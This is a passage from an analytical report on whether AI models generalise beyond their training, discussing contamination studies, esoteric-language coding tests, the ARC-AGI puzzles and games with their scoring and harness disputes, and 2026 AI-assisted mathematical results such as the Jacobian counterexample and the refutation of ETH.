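GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model from 2025, lost the fewest points but had the largest proportional increase in errors. Most of its reasoning traces suggested that it had detected the typos.

Unlike the small model trained on clean stories, these three models must have seen typos in training, since the web is full of them. The drop therefore shows that they are sensitive to typos, but not that they fail on unfamiliar input. A typo in an important word can also make a question ambiguous to anyone.

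A general weakness of altered tasks is that the change may make a task harder as well as less familiar. People also add more slowly in base nine than in base ten. To separate the two effects, a tester would need people or models that had practised the altered version as much as the ordinary one. Altered tasks also don't stay unfamiliar for long, because a developer who knows about base-nine addition can generate a million training examples with a few lines of code.

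### Using rare material

Sharma and Chopra looked for material that developers would have no reason to train on, and chose five programming languages invented as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has only eight commands, Whitespace consists entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and programs in Shakespeare look like plays. On GitHub, the main site for sharing code, they counted 684,596 projects tagged as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare. All five languages can in principle express any program that Python can, so the same 80 problems could be set in each.

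The best models solved all 80 problems in Python. In the obscure languages, even with a manual in the prompt, the highest score was 11.2%. GPT-5.4 achieved it in Befunge-98, with up to five attempts per problem and error messages after each. No model solved any problem above the easiest of four levels, or any problem in Whitespace. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the average score by only 0.8 percentage points. The ICLR conference version of *EsoLang-Bench* concludes that examples in a prompt mainly activate what a model has already learned, instead of enabling "genuine learning".

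A later experiment by two of the same researchers and a colleague suggests that conclusion is too strong. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra gave six coding agents problems in four of the five languages. The agents could edit files, run their programs and submit them to hidden tests. In *The Metaprogramming Reflex*, Vaughan (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9% and Kimi K2.5 solved 11.3%. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the two strongest agents often wrote a Python program to generate code in the unfamiliar language, and corrected the Python program until the generated code worked.

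GPT-5.4 had also taken the earlier test, so the low scores there did not reflect a fixed limit on what it could do with an unfamiliar language. It seems to have lacked the chance to try things out and revise them. Under this report's definition, an agent that finds a workable method through trial and error has adapted. But GPT-5.4 also turned the unfamiliar task into a very familiar one, writing Python. That doesn't matter to a company that only needs a Brainfuck program, though it makes the result weaker evidence of learning to think in a new language.

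Rarity is an imperfect substitute for novelty. Two thousand projects are far fewer than Python has, but far more than a person would need to learn Brainfuck, and programmers have published tools that generate Brainfuck from other languages. The languages are also difficult by design, so even a programmer who knew them as well as Python would still do somewhat worse in them. The argument that nobody has a commercial reason to train on these languages also weakens once a benchmark uses them to rank models.

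### Searching open training data

A few developers publish all the data their models were trained on, so researchers can search it directly for contamination. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model, for "semantic duplicates". These are training items from which a model could learn to solve a test item, even if the two share no wording. They include near copies and problems that share only the method of solution.

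The researchers took a random 1% of the data from the first stage of training and all the data from the later stages, about 260 gigabytes of text. An embedding model turned each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings got similar lists. For each test problem, they collected the closest passages, and a language model judged which were duplicates.

They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a test of basic Python programming, and for 76% of the problems in a test drawn from the programming contests on Codeforces. They also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a test of logic puzzles, in the data for one of the later stages, an error that Olmo's developers have since corrected. Standard filters would have removed few of the semantic duplicates. For the contest problems, the best filter caught 6.5% of them, and all the filters together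 caught 11%. For MBPP, all the filters together caught 0.6%.

The shares of affected problems depend heavily on the judge. The researchers checked up to 100 passages per problem in each part of the training data. If a judge wrongly accepted 1% of unrelated passages, with errors independent of one another, it would find a false duplicate for 63% of the problems. In a check against human labels, the judge accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates. A stronger model reviewed the pairs the judge had accepted, which should have removed many of these errors. But the true shares could be higher, because the judge missed some real duplicates and the researchers did not search 99% of the first-stage data.

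The researchers also tested whether such duplicates affect test scores. They trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the problems in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, and its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the other half. Training on non-duplicate passages about similar topics barely changed the score. When they mixed in duplicates at a rate of 4 per 10,000 training items, their estimate of the natural rate, accuracy on the MuSR problems without duplicates still rose by 10 to 11 points.

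The gain extended to problems that had no duplicates in training, so the model had learned something general about MuSR. But its score on a related test of detective stories stayed about the same. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, because it extends to other items from the same benchmark but not to similar benchmarks. However, Olmo 3 scored only 28% on the detective stories, where guessing gives about 24%, so the stories may have been too hard for any improvement to show.

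A useful test of whether similar training data should count against a model is whether the model generalises only shallowly, so that the practice doesn't help with other kinds of problems. For example, one MBPP problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list. Any large collection of code contains such functions, and a programmer who learned from them would not have cheated. But this method can't be applied directly to models whose developers keep their data secret, including the strongest ones.

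### A wider boundary or an ability to adapt

When a new model succeeds at a task an older one would have failed, the reason may simply be that its training covered more. The blogger shash42 argues in *Does "generalization" generalize?* that developers no longer need a test's items to prepare for it. A description of the kind of task is enough, because they can pay people to write examples or have models transform existing data into the right form. Keeping the items secret, as the makers of the ARC puzzles do, or replacing them with new ones of the same kind therefore gives limited protection. On this view, good results on any fixed kind of task mainly show that training now covers it.

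The essay treats generalisation as a matter of degree and doesn't conclude that models only repeat what they have seen. How well a model generalises depends on how far a task is from the training data and how much training went into nearby tasks. Models often do well on coding requests that combine familiar elements in new ways. People also generalise better in some areas than in others, according to the essay, because evolution prepared us much better for changes in our physical surroundings than for abstract mathematics. There are far too many describable tasks to train a model for all of them, and people keep finding new ones. The essay therefore recommends measuring how efficiently a model learns from interaction when the task changes unpredictably.

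Wang, Liu and colleagues focus more on the system around the model. They argue that adjusting a model's parameters can never be enough, because some situations require information that is in neither the parameters nor the data at hand, such as yesterday's news. They propose agents that notice when they are handling an input badly, choose a response and check the result. An agent might look something up, run a calculation, break the problem into parts or ask a person. It can do this without knowing its training distribution, as long as it has some sign that things are going wrong.

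The formal argument from Wang, Liu and colleagues is weaker than it looks. They define the situations an agent can handle as those the model can handle plus those that outside resources make possible, so the agent can handle at least as many as the model alone. They call this "tautological by design". Access to a news site also isn't much of an adaptation if the developers trained the model to search whenever a question contains a recent date. Wang, Liu and colleagues' own definition is stricter, because it also requires an agent to be able to update its parameters or prompt and to choose its response according to what is unfamiliar. They concede that many existing systems may not qualify.

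The experiments give each side some support. GPT-5.4 did far better in the obscure languages once it could run programs and correct them, which wider training alone can't explain. But the best agents relied on Python, which they knew from training. The CLIP experiments suggest that wide training can itself make adaptation easier, since models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Chollet's measure would still count that prior knowledge against the model.

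Comparing early and late attempts, as SAIL-ON did, would help distinguish the two explanations, especially if a tester drew the task's rules at random after the model's training ended. But a strong model may work out the rules from the instructions before its first attempt, and its scores would then look just like those of a model that had seen the rules in training.

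## What have tests built from unfamiliar puzzles and games shown?

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles without written instructions, so a solver has to infer each puzzle's rule from a few examples. Chollet introduced it in 2019 alongside his formula for intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he founded with Mike Knoop, maintains the series and runs yearly competitions on it.

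A puzzle contains pairs of coloured grids, with up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. One rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. Here is an invented puzzle of the same form, with B for blue, R for red and a dot for an empty cell:

```
Example 1    . . . . . . .         . . . . . . .
             . B B . . B .    →    . R R . . B .
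             . B B . . . .         . R R . . . .
```

Example 2    B . . . . B .         R . . . . B .
             B . . B . . .    →    R . . B . . .
             B . . . . . .         R . . . . . .

Test         . B . . . . .
             . . . . B B .    →    ?
             . . . . B B B
```

The intended rule is that the largest shape turns red, so the correct answer colours the five-cell shape on the right. But in both examples the largest shape is also the leftmost. A solver who thinks the leftmost shape turns red would colour the single cell and be wrong. If the largest shape in the test grid were on the left, the same solver would get full marks, because ARC checks only the finished grid.

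In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Beger, Mitchell and colleagues gave models simple puzzles in the ARC format and asked them to state the rule behind each answer. When the grids came as text, some models matched people's accuracy, but their rules captured the intended idea much less often than people's did. When the grids came as images, accuracy fell sharply, although the models still often stated the intended rule and then failed to apply it. Scoring only the finished grids can therefore overstate or understate a model's abstract reasoning.

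### Shared knowledge and hidden puzzles

Because nobody can list everything a model knows, Chollet intended the puzzles to require only core knowledge, a term from developmental psychology for basic ideas that people share regardless of schooling. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) lists four parts of this knowledge: objects persist and can collide; shapes have symmetries, insides and outsides; things fall and bounce; and some things act on purpose. The newer tests exclude numbers, letters, pictures of real things such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go".

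The official scores come from puzzles that ARC Prize keeps hidden. It tests commercial models on a semi-private set, which it has to send to the companies' servers, and keeps a fully private set for its competitions.

On the first version, the winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights on each puzzle's examples before it answers. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 then made rapid progress by working through long chains of thought.

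Version 2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but required more steps, so people took about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two to ten people attempted each puzzle and that people could solve all of them without training. The best competition entry that year solved 24%.

That version stayed difficult for little more than a year. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists scores of 92.5% for GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 in November. Competition entries, which have to run offline on modest hardware, reached similar scores. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% and that four teams passed 85%.

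Practice may explain part of this rise. While checking Gemini 3 Deep Think, ARC Prize noticed that the model's reasoning contained "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". ARC's data files store colours as numbers, and the model matched both colours correctly even though the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colour code. The model had evidently learned the format from its training data.

Knowing the colour code wouldn't solve a puzzle by itself. ARC Prize is more worried about a method that exploits how easy the answers are to check. A developer can have a model generate ARC-like puzzles and solve them, keep the correct solutions, train on the reasoning behind them, and repeat this millions of times. The hidden puzzles then fall between ones the model has practised, so solving them takes little adaptation. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with both versions, intentionally or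 not. The Gemini reasoning is evidence of exposure, but it doesn't show how many points the exposure added.

This worry conflicts with the same paper's statement that no previously learned heuristics help with version 1. The restriction to core knowledge keeps out facts about the world, but a solver can still practise looking for common rules, such as "the largest shape changes colour".

### A game without instructions

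ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, she can press up to five keys, click on a cell, or undo a move. Nobody tells her what the keys do or how to win. She might press a key and see a block slide until it hits a wall, then find that touching a certain shape ends the level. The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't help.

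The first level is easy enough for the player to learn how the game works. Later levels add complications and require her to combine what she has learned. In the game tu93, she finds her way through a maze, then has to deal with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize's designers required that random play win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, except on some opening levels.

A SAIL-ON agent knew the ordinary game and had to notice when one thing changed. In ARC-AGI-3, everything about the game is new from the start, so the system has no old strategy to give up. ARC-AGI-3 requires exploration and learning, but it is a weaker test of whether a system notices that its knowledge is out of date.

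ARC Prize also tried to measure whether its games differ from one another. Two games were probably too similar if one program could play both and was less than half the combined length of two separate programs. This practical test is related to Chollet's measure of relative complexity, but it compares the games with each other, not with whatever a model practised in training.

The collection has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 fully private ones. The public games are easier, and the hidden ones mostly work differently, so practising on the public games should help less than it did with the earlier versions.

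### Counting actions

A player's score on a level depends on how many actions she takes to finish it the first time she sees it. If $h$ is the human baseline and $a$ is the number of actions a model takes, the level score is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores $(1/2)^2$, or 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking, writing notes and running code don't lower the score.

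Later levels count for more, with level 5 worth five times as much as level 1. Suppose a game has five levels. A model matches the baseline on the first three, takes twice as many actions on the fourth, and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is

$$\frac{1 + 2 + 3 + 4 \times 0.25 + 0}{15} \approx 47\%$$

In April 2026, ARC Prize changed the baseline to the upper median among the people who finished the level, which is the third-best player if four or five people finished, according to ARC Prize's documentation. It also changed the cap on level scores to 1.15, which gives a model some credit for beating the baseline. Without a cap, a model that found a two-move solution to a level that takes people twenty moves would score 100 times the normal maximum. (The formula in the ARC-AGI-3 paper squares the ratio after capping it, which would allow about 1.32, but the paper's text and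 the documentation both give 1.15.) A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of its levels that the model finished, so speed on early levels can't make up for missing the last one.

When ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game completed every level, which was the requirement for including a game. The human baseline counts only people who finished, so those who gave up don't lower it. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's gameplay logs that the average tester would score about 48% on the public games. A model that scores 50% may therefore be doing about as well as an ordinary person.

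### From below 1% to 100%

At the launch in March, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of four leading models, 0.50%, and Grok 4.20 had the lowest, 0.10%. ARC Prize stopped a model once it had used five times the baseline on a level. A model that finished a level at that limit would still earn 4% for it, so scores this low mean the models finished very little. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

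The scores then rose within months. ARC Prize runs every model with a minimal harness that it calls Standard, and since September it has also used a Provider Adapter, which lets a model use the memory features that its own developer built:

| Model | 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
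| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The Standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal. The benchmark is saturated only with the Provider Adapter, where the leading models are within a few points of one another. With the Standard harness, more than 30 points separate Fable 5.2 from Gemini 4 Argon. The ranking also depends on the harness, since Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra on one and loses to it on the other.

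In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that Astra, using the Provider Adapter and its highest reasoning setting, took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

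Astra was much less efficient when measured by cost. Its best run cost 18,817 dollars for 55 games, or about 342 dollars per game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly 13 dollars per attempted game before bonuses. Whether Astra learns more efficiently than a person therefore depends on whether one counts moves or money. Counting moves makes sense if experience is scarce or dangerous, as it is for a robot that can break things. But it puts no limit on how much computation a system can use in place of experience, and neither does Chollet's formula.

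### What the harness contributes

ARC Prize wanted to test models rather than the ingenuity of the people who build software around them. For the official launch scores, it gave every model the same short prompt, with instructions to win the game and reply with an action. The model's reply carried over to the next turn, so it could keep notes, but it had no tools.

One reason for this choice was an experiment with harnesses that researchers had developed using three public games. On a variant of a game they had not worked with, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% with and without the harness. The 97.1% shows that the model could read the grids and send valid moves, so poor perception did not cause its failure without the harness. ARC Prize also concluded that performance with engineered harnesses does not transfer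 to unseen games, but these two results don't support so strong a conclusion, because the harness helped on one of the two unfamiliar games. It let the model run code to search its own history, which is useful for many tasks besides ARC.

In July, OpenAI objected that the official harness had handicapped its model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Even with no other text, that limit fits only about 42 grids of 4,096 cells each, and a single level can take 50 moves.

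OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products and did not design them for ARC.

News coverage compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, which is misleading because GPT-5.6 Sol was tested on the public games and Opus 5 on the harder semi-private ones. The effect of the settings on GPT-5.6 Sol is still clear, since both of its scores come from the same games.

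Chollet largely accepted the objection. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but considered general settings fair if every customer can use them. He acknowledged that different settings for different companies could make comparisons uneven, and asked for clear reporting of the settings and the cost.

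It seems right to let a model keep its earlier reasoning but not use code. The human testers remembered what they had been thinking one move earlier, so a model that can do the same is closer to their situation, but they had neither a computer to program nor a notepad. The Standard harness is still useful for measuring how well a model decides what to write down when its notes are all it will have. Astra's results suggest that this is a separate skill. Its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness, depending on how much it reasoned, but stayed between 96.7% and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

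Astra made far better use of the memory a harness provides than the older GPT-5.6 Sol did. This makes it hard to accept the claim in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) that the harness fully explains the 99.9%. In OpenAI's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol also had retained reasoning and compaction, but scored 38.3% on the easier public games. Astra scored at least 96.7% on the harder ones with similar features.

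Specially built harnesses can achieve nearly as much on the public games with weaker models. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe one, called Schema, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. It makes a model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program's predictions against what happens, and plan its moves inside the program. Schema scored 99% with two Claude models and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers reran any game with a score below 80, using a stronger model or setting, and kept the better result, which can only raise the total. Anyone can also study the games. To show how little a perfect public score means, ARC Prize released a harness that gets 100% by replaying the moves of human players.

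### A mathematician that fails at puzzle games

GPT-5.6 Sol had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture when it scored 7.8%. This long-standing conjecture says that certain networks always contain a set of loops that uses every link exactly twice. It seems odd that a system that can prove this fails at games that members of the public finish in about eight minutes.

OpenAI's experiment explains part of the contrast. With its memory restored, GPT-5.6 Sol scored not far below the 48% that OpenAI estimated for an average tester on the same games. The 7.8% shows that the model could not learn an unfamiliar game while losing its reasoning after every move, so it is poor evidence that the model could not learn one at all. Losing its reasoning that often would also make it very hard for the model to prove a theorem.

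ARC Prize argues that the reasoning of such models depends on what they know. They do well in fields that their training covered and where a computer can check answers, such as mathematics, and much less well elsewhere. On this view, the model could produce the proof and still score low on the games because it had a great deal of preparation for mathematics and little for the games. Preparation could also account for the remaining difference between 38.3% and the later scores near 100%. If so, a high score on the games, like the proof, could be a product of preparation.

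### How to read the saturation

Scores near 100% have three possible explanations, which can all be partly true. The models may have learned to adapt to new games. Their developers may have trained them on so many similar games that little in the test was new to them. Or the games may be so narrow that success on them is weak evidence of ability at anything else.

The record of Astra's play is evidence of real adaptation. In one game with parts that extend and rotate, it used shorthand to track the length of each part, the location of the controls and the sequence of changes it planned. In the maze game, with a harness that let it run code, it wrote more programs as the game grew more complicated. It started with one for navigation, then added one for combat, one for the patrols and a fourth to check its predictions against what it observed. These programs depended on what happened in that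 game, so a stored answer can't account for them.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes similar learning in a competition entry. The entry uses an open model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit the competition's limited hardware. Its agents try a few actions to test an idea about the rules, then save confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable code in files they can consult later. The test games do not change the model's weights. The entry scored 75.56% on the competition's public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard.

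The competition also makes it unlikely that leaked games explain the general rise. Companies receive the semi-private games whenever ARC Prize tests their models, so a few could in principle have reached later training data. The competition used the fully private games, which don't leave ARC Prize's control in this way, and according to Faisal the team Tufa Labs won it with 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3. But Tufa Labs built its system specifically for ARC, so the score is evidence about new games but not about a new kind of task.

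Training on similar games is much harder to rule out than leaks. Anyone can play the 25 public games and write thousands more in the same format, or have a model write them. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI, Google or Anthropic did this. On the Standard harness, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months, which could reflect broad improvement, targeted practice or both.

Scores on the older puzzles weakly suggest that practice with one format does not simply carry over to another. On ARC Prize's results page, Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% on version 2, which uses grid puzzles, and 2.55% on version 3, which uses games. Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 61.3% and 2.82%. If version 2 measured a general ability to work out unfamiliar rules, these models might be expected to finish at least a fair number of the games, so the gap could reflect heavy practice on grid puzzles. It could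 also have other causes, because the games require memory and exploration as well, and GPT-5.6 Sol's results show that a harness can interfere badly with both.

Astra's efficiency is ambiguous for the same reason. A fast learner would need fewer moves than the human baseline, but so would a player who had already seen hundreds of similar games and knew what to try first. ARC Prize's testers had never seen such games. A fairer comparison would include people who had practised on all 25 public games before playing the hidden ones. If practice halved their moves, Astra's advantage would look like the result of familiarity with the format. That explanation would be weaker if practice made little difference.

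Small, specialised programs provide the best evidence that the grid puzzles, at least, are narrow. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half, using only ARC puzzles, and it solved 44% of the public test puzzles of version 1. He notes that every concept needed for the test puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger used a program with no neural network, which searches for short rules using built-in detectors for core knowledge. It solved 13.33% of the public test puzzles of version 2. Neither system can do much else, so a moderate score on the puzzles does not require general intelligence. However, both scores are far below today's best, and neither result is about the games.

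A simple approach also did surprisingly well on the games. In a 2025 preview competition with three hidden games, the winning entry was a small network that learned to predict which actions would change the picture. It explored widely, relying on chance to find a solution, and scored 12.58%. ARC Prize later excluded games that random play could win too easily and chose a scoring rule that penalizes wasted moves, so this approach should do much worse on the final version.

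OpenAI says in its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, but ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of general intelligence. It points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and that the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. A player can therefore trust a rule after seeing it work once or twice, which is rarely safe elsewhere. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of claims about language models, called the system impressive and welcomed its use of symbolic models of the games. He thinks the key open question is how robust that ability is, and he expects many problems in open-ended tasks.

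The evidence best supports a limited conclusion, that in small, predictable games the best models can now discover unstated rules and goals and use them as efficiently as people do. This is adaptation even if the models learned how to do it through extensive training on other games, since people also benefit from experience with games. Researchers don't yet know how much a game can differ from the ones the models practised before this ability fails. The ARC scores can't show this because nobody has measured how much the hidden games differ from the training data.

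### New games for every test

A hidden set of games becomes less useful as developers learn what kind of game it contains. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (Lance Ying and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes suites of games with new and continually refreshed underlying structures, to measure how quickly an agent builds a working model of a game by playing it. ARC-AGI-3 has a similar aim, and it also hides the rules and counts the actions an agent takes to discover them. The main difference is that ARC Prize tests one model after another on the same hidden set.

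A model can't have practised on a game written after its training ended, but the game's structure may still be familiar. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training data ended. The game is a sequel, and players had been writing about the first one for years. ARC Prize's check on program length would be a better guide to whether a game's structure is new if a tester applied it to existing games as well as to other games in the collection.

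Continually supplying new games would also take a lot of work. ARC Prize set up a studio, tested 414 games on 486 people, and kept 135. The testers were fairly cheap, at about 130 dollars for ten attempts at a game. The designers often found it harder to think of a new game than to program it. A program that generated games would solve this problem, but its games would all come from one distribution, and a developer who knew roughly how the generator worked could build a similar one for training.

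Replacing the games also makes scores harder to compare. If next year's model does better on next year's games, either the model has improved or the games are easier. ARC Prize partly solves this by scoring models against a human baseline, since a game that is easier for a model will often be easier for people too. This fails when a game's difficulty differs between models and people, as in a game that requires a long calculation, which a model can do between moves without lowering its score.

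## Do new mathematical and scientific results count as going beyond training?

Unsolved mathematical problems are new tasks that no tester has to design, and in 2026 AI systems solved some of the best-known ones. The argument for counting these results as evidence is that nobody knew the answers, so no training set contained them and no developer could have built them into the system. The answers were therefore new to both the system and its developers, which meets Chollet's developer-aware standard as far as the answers are concerned. This is also a stricter requirement than the Lovelace test's, which required only that designers be unable to explain an output.

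*Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (Cook, 2026) describes an informal check on the claim about training data. A couple of days after a mathematician at Anthropic used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, Cook asked Claude what most mathematicians had believed beforehand. Claude replied that the question was mistaken because the conjecture was still open.

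But a discovery also involves a question and a method, and either can be old when the answer is new. The three results below show this in different ways, though others from the year are more famous. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reports that by September an internal model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, and more than 100 other long-standing problems.

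### Points one unit apart

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with unit spacing gives nearly $2n$ pairs. Erdős did better by rescaling the grid. Away from the edges, each point has four neighbours at distance 1 but twelve at distance 5, because 25 is both $5^2 + 0^2$ and $3^2 + 4^2$. If we shrink the grid to a fifth of its size, those distances become 1, and a large grid has nearly $6n$ pairs. Distances that arise in more ways give more pairs, up to about

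$$n^{1 + c/\log\log n}$$

for some constant $c$. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, and Erdős conjectured that this would happen with every arrangement. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved this. There are ever larger sets of points with at least $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ unit distances, where $\varepsilon$ is a fixed number above zero.

Nine mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, examined the proof and simplified it in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. In their version, $\varepsilon$ is about $6 \times 10^{-38}$, which is tiny but enough to refute the conjecture.

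The points of Erdős's grid correspond to the complex numbers $a + bi$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers. An obvious way to generalise his construction is to pick a richer number system and take more and more points from it. Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains that this gives Erdős's bound again whichever system is used, so there was no sign that changing the system would help. The model instead fixed the size limit on the points and used a sequence of systems of increasing degree, which roughly means that their numbers have more and more independent coordinates. It then projected the points onto the plane.

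Much of the material was already in the literature. Mathematicians had known how to build suitable sequences of number systems since the 1960s and had used them to construct codes. An important counting step resembles an argument by Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh. Letting the degree grow was new for this problem, but it had occurred to Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, when he briefly looked for a counterexample. He made no progress, and he calls the approach "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

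The model gave a new answer to an eighty-year-old question, using a new combination of mostly known parts. It also chose where to look. Arul Shankar, who read its chain of thought, reports that it spent a large majority of its effort trying to construct a counterexample, although most experts believed the conjecture. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that a group like the nine would also have found one if somebody had assembled them to look for it and they had spent as long on it as they spent on the model's proof. But before the model's result, nobody had a particular reason to assemble such a group.

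### The Jacobian counterexample

A polynomial map turns a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. For example, the map from $(x, y)$ to $(x + y^2,\; y)$ has an inverse that takes $(u, v)$ back to $(u - v^2,\; v)$. The Jacobian determinant describes how a map stretches or shrinks space near each point. If it isn't zero at a point, the map has an inverse in a small region around that point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map has a single polynomial inverse that works everywhere.

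In July 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a map in three variables that is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Such a map must send two different points to the same place, so it can be checked by calculating a determinant and putting two points into the formulas. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz verified the map by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). Terence Tao notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the map is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. Even a short answer can be hard to find, because there are about $10^{30}$ possible strings of 100 bits.

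It is harder to tell what was new in the method. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen complain that the AI did not explain its answer. They could show why the formulas combine the variables as they do, but not where the coefficients come from. The division of labour is also less clear than for the unit distance problem. According to Ramos and colleagues, Alpöge's announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with "work leading to the map".

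### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The third result concerns the 3-SAT problem. The input is a list of conditions, each with three parts, such as "$x$ is true, or $y$ is false, or $z$ is true". The task is to decide whether any assignment of true and false meets them all. With $n$ variables, there are $2^n$ assignments to try. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, from 1999, held that every algorithm for 3-SAT would need exponential time, at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant $c > 0$. Researchers used it to derive many other results about which problems are hard.

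OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October. As Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog he shares with Bill Gasarch, the algorithm solves a problem with $n$ variables and $m$ conditions in time

$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\; 2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

The second exponent eventually falls below $cn$ for every positive $c$, because $\log\log n$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{\log n}$. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that this version of the algorithm tries every assignment unless the input has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and conditions. The discovery therefore changes what people know about 3-SAT but doesn't help anyone solve a real instance faster.

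Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a separate refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input, writing 14 million tokens in the process. Two mathematicians posted simpler proofs within days of OpenAI's announcement, and Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports another a month later.

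The simpler proofs' authors knew that the hypothesis was false and had a proof to start from. People who worked on it for the previous 27 years had neither, so the simpler proofs don't necessarily show that existing methods had been close to the answer all along. Tsimerman similarly warns that people could easily call the unit distance proof obvious after reading it.

Citations don't reliably show how far the method was from earlier work either. The Anthropic paper has 92 references, on subjects from satisfiability to the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. Anthropic's researchers worked with Claude on the presentation, so the list may not match what Claude drew on when it found the algorithm. Wood points out that the unit distance paper failed to cite closely related work with which the model was "in some sense 'familiar'".

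### An unknown answer can still be a familiar task

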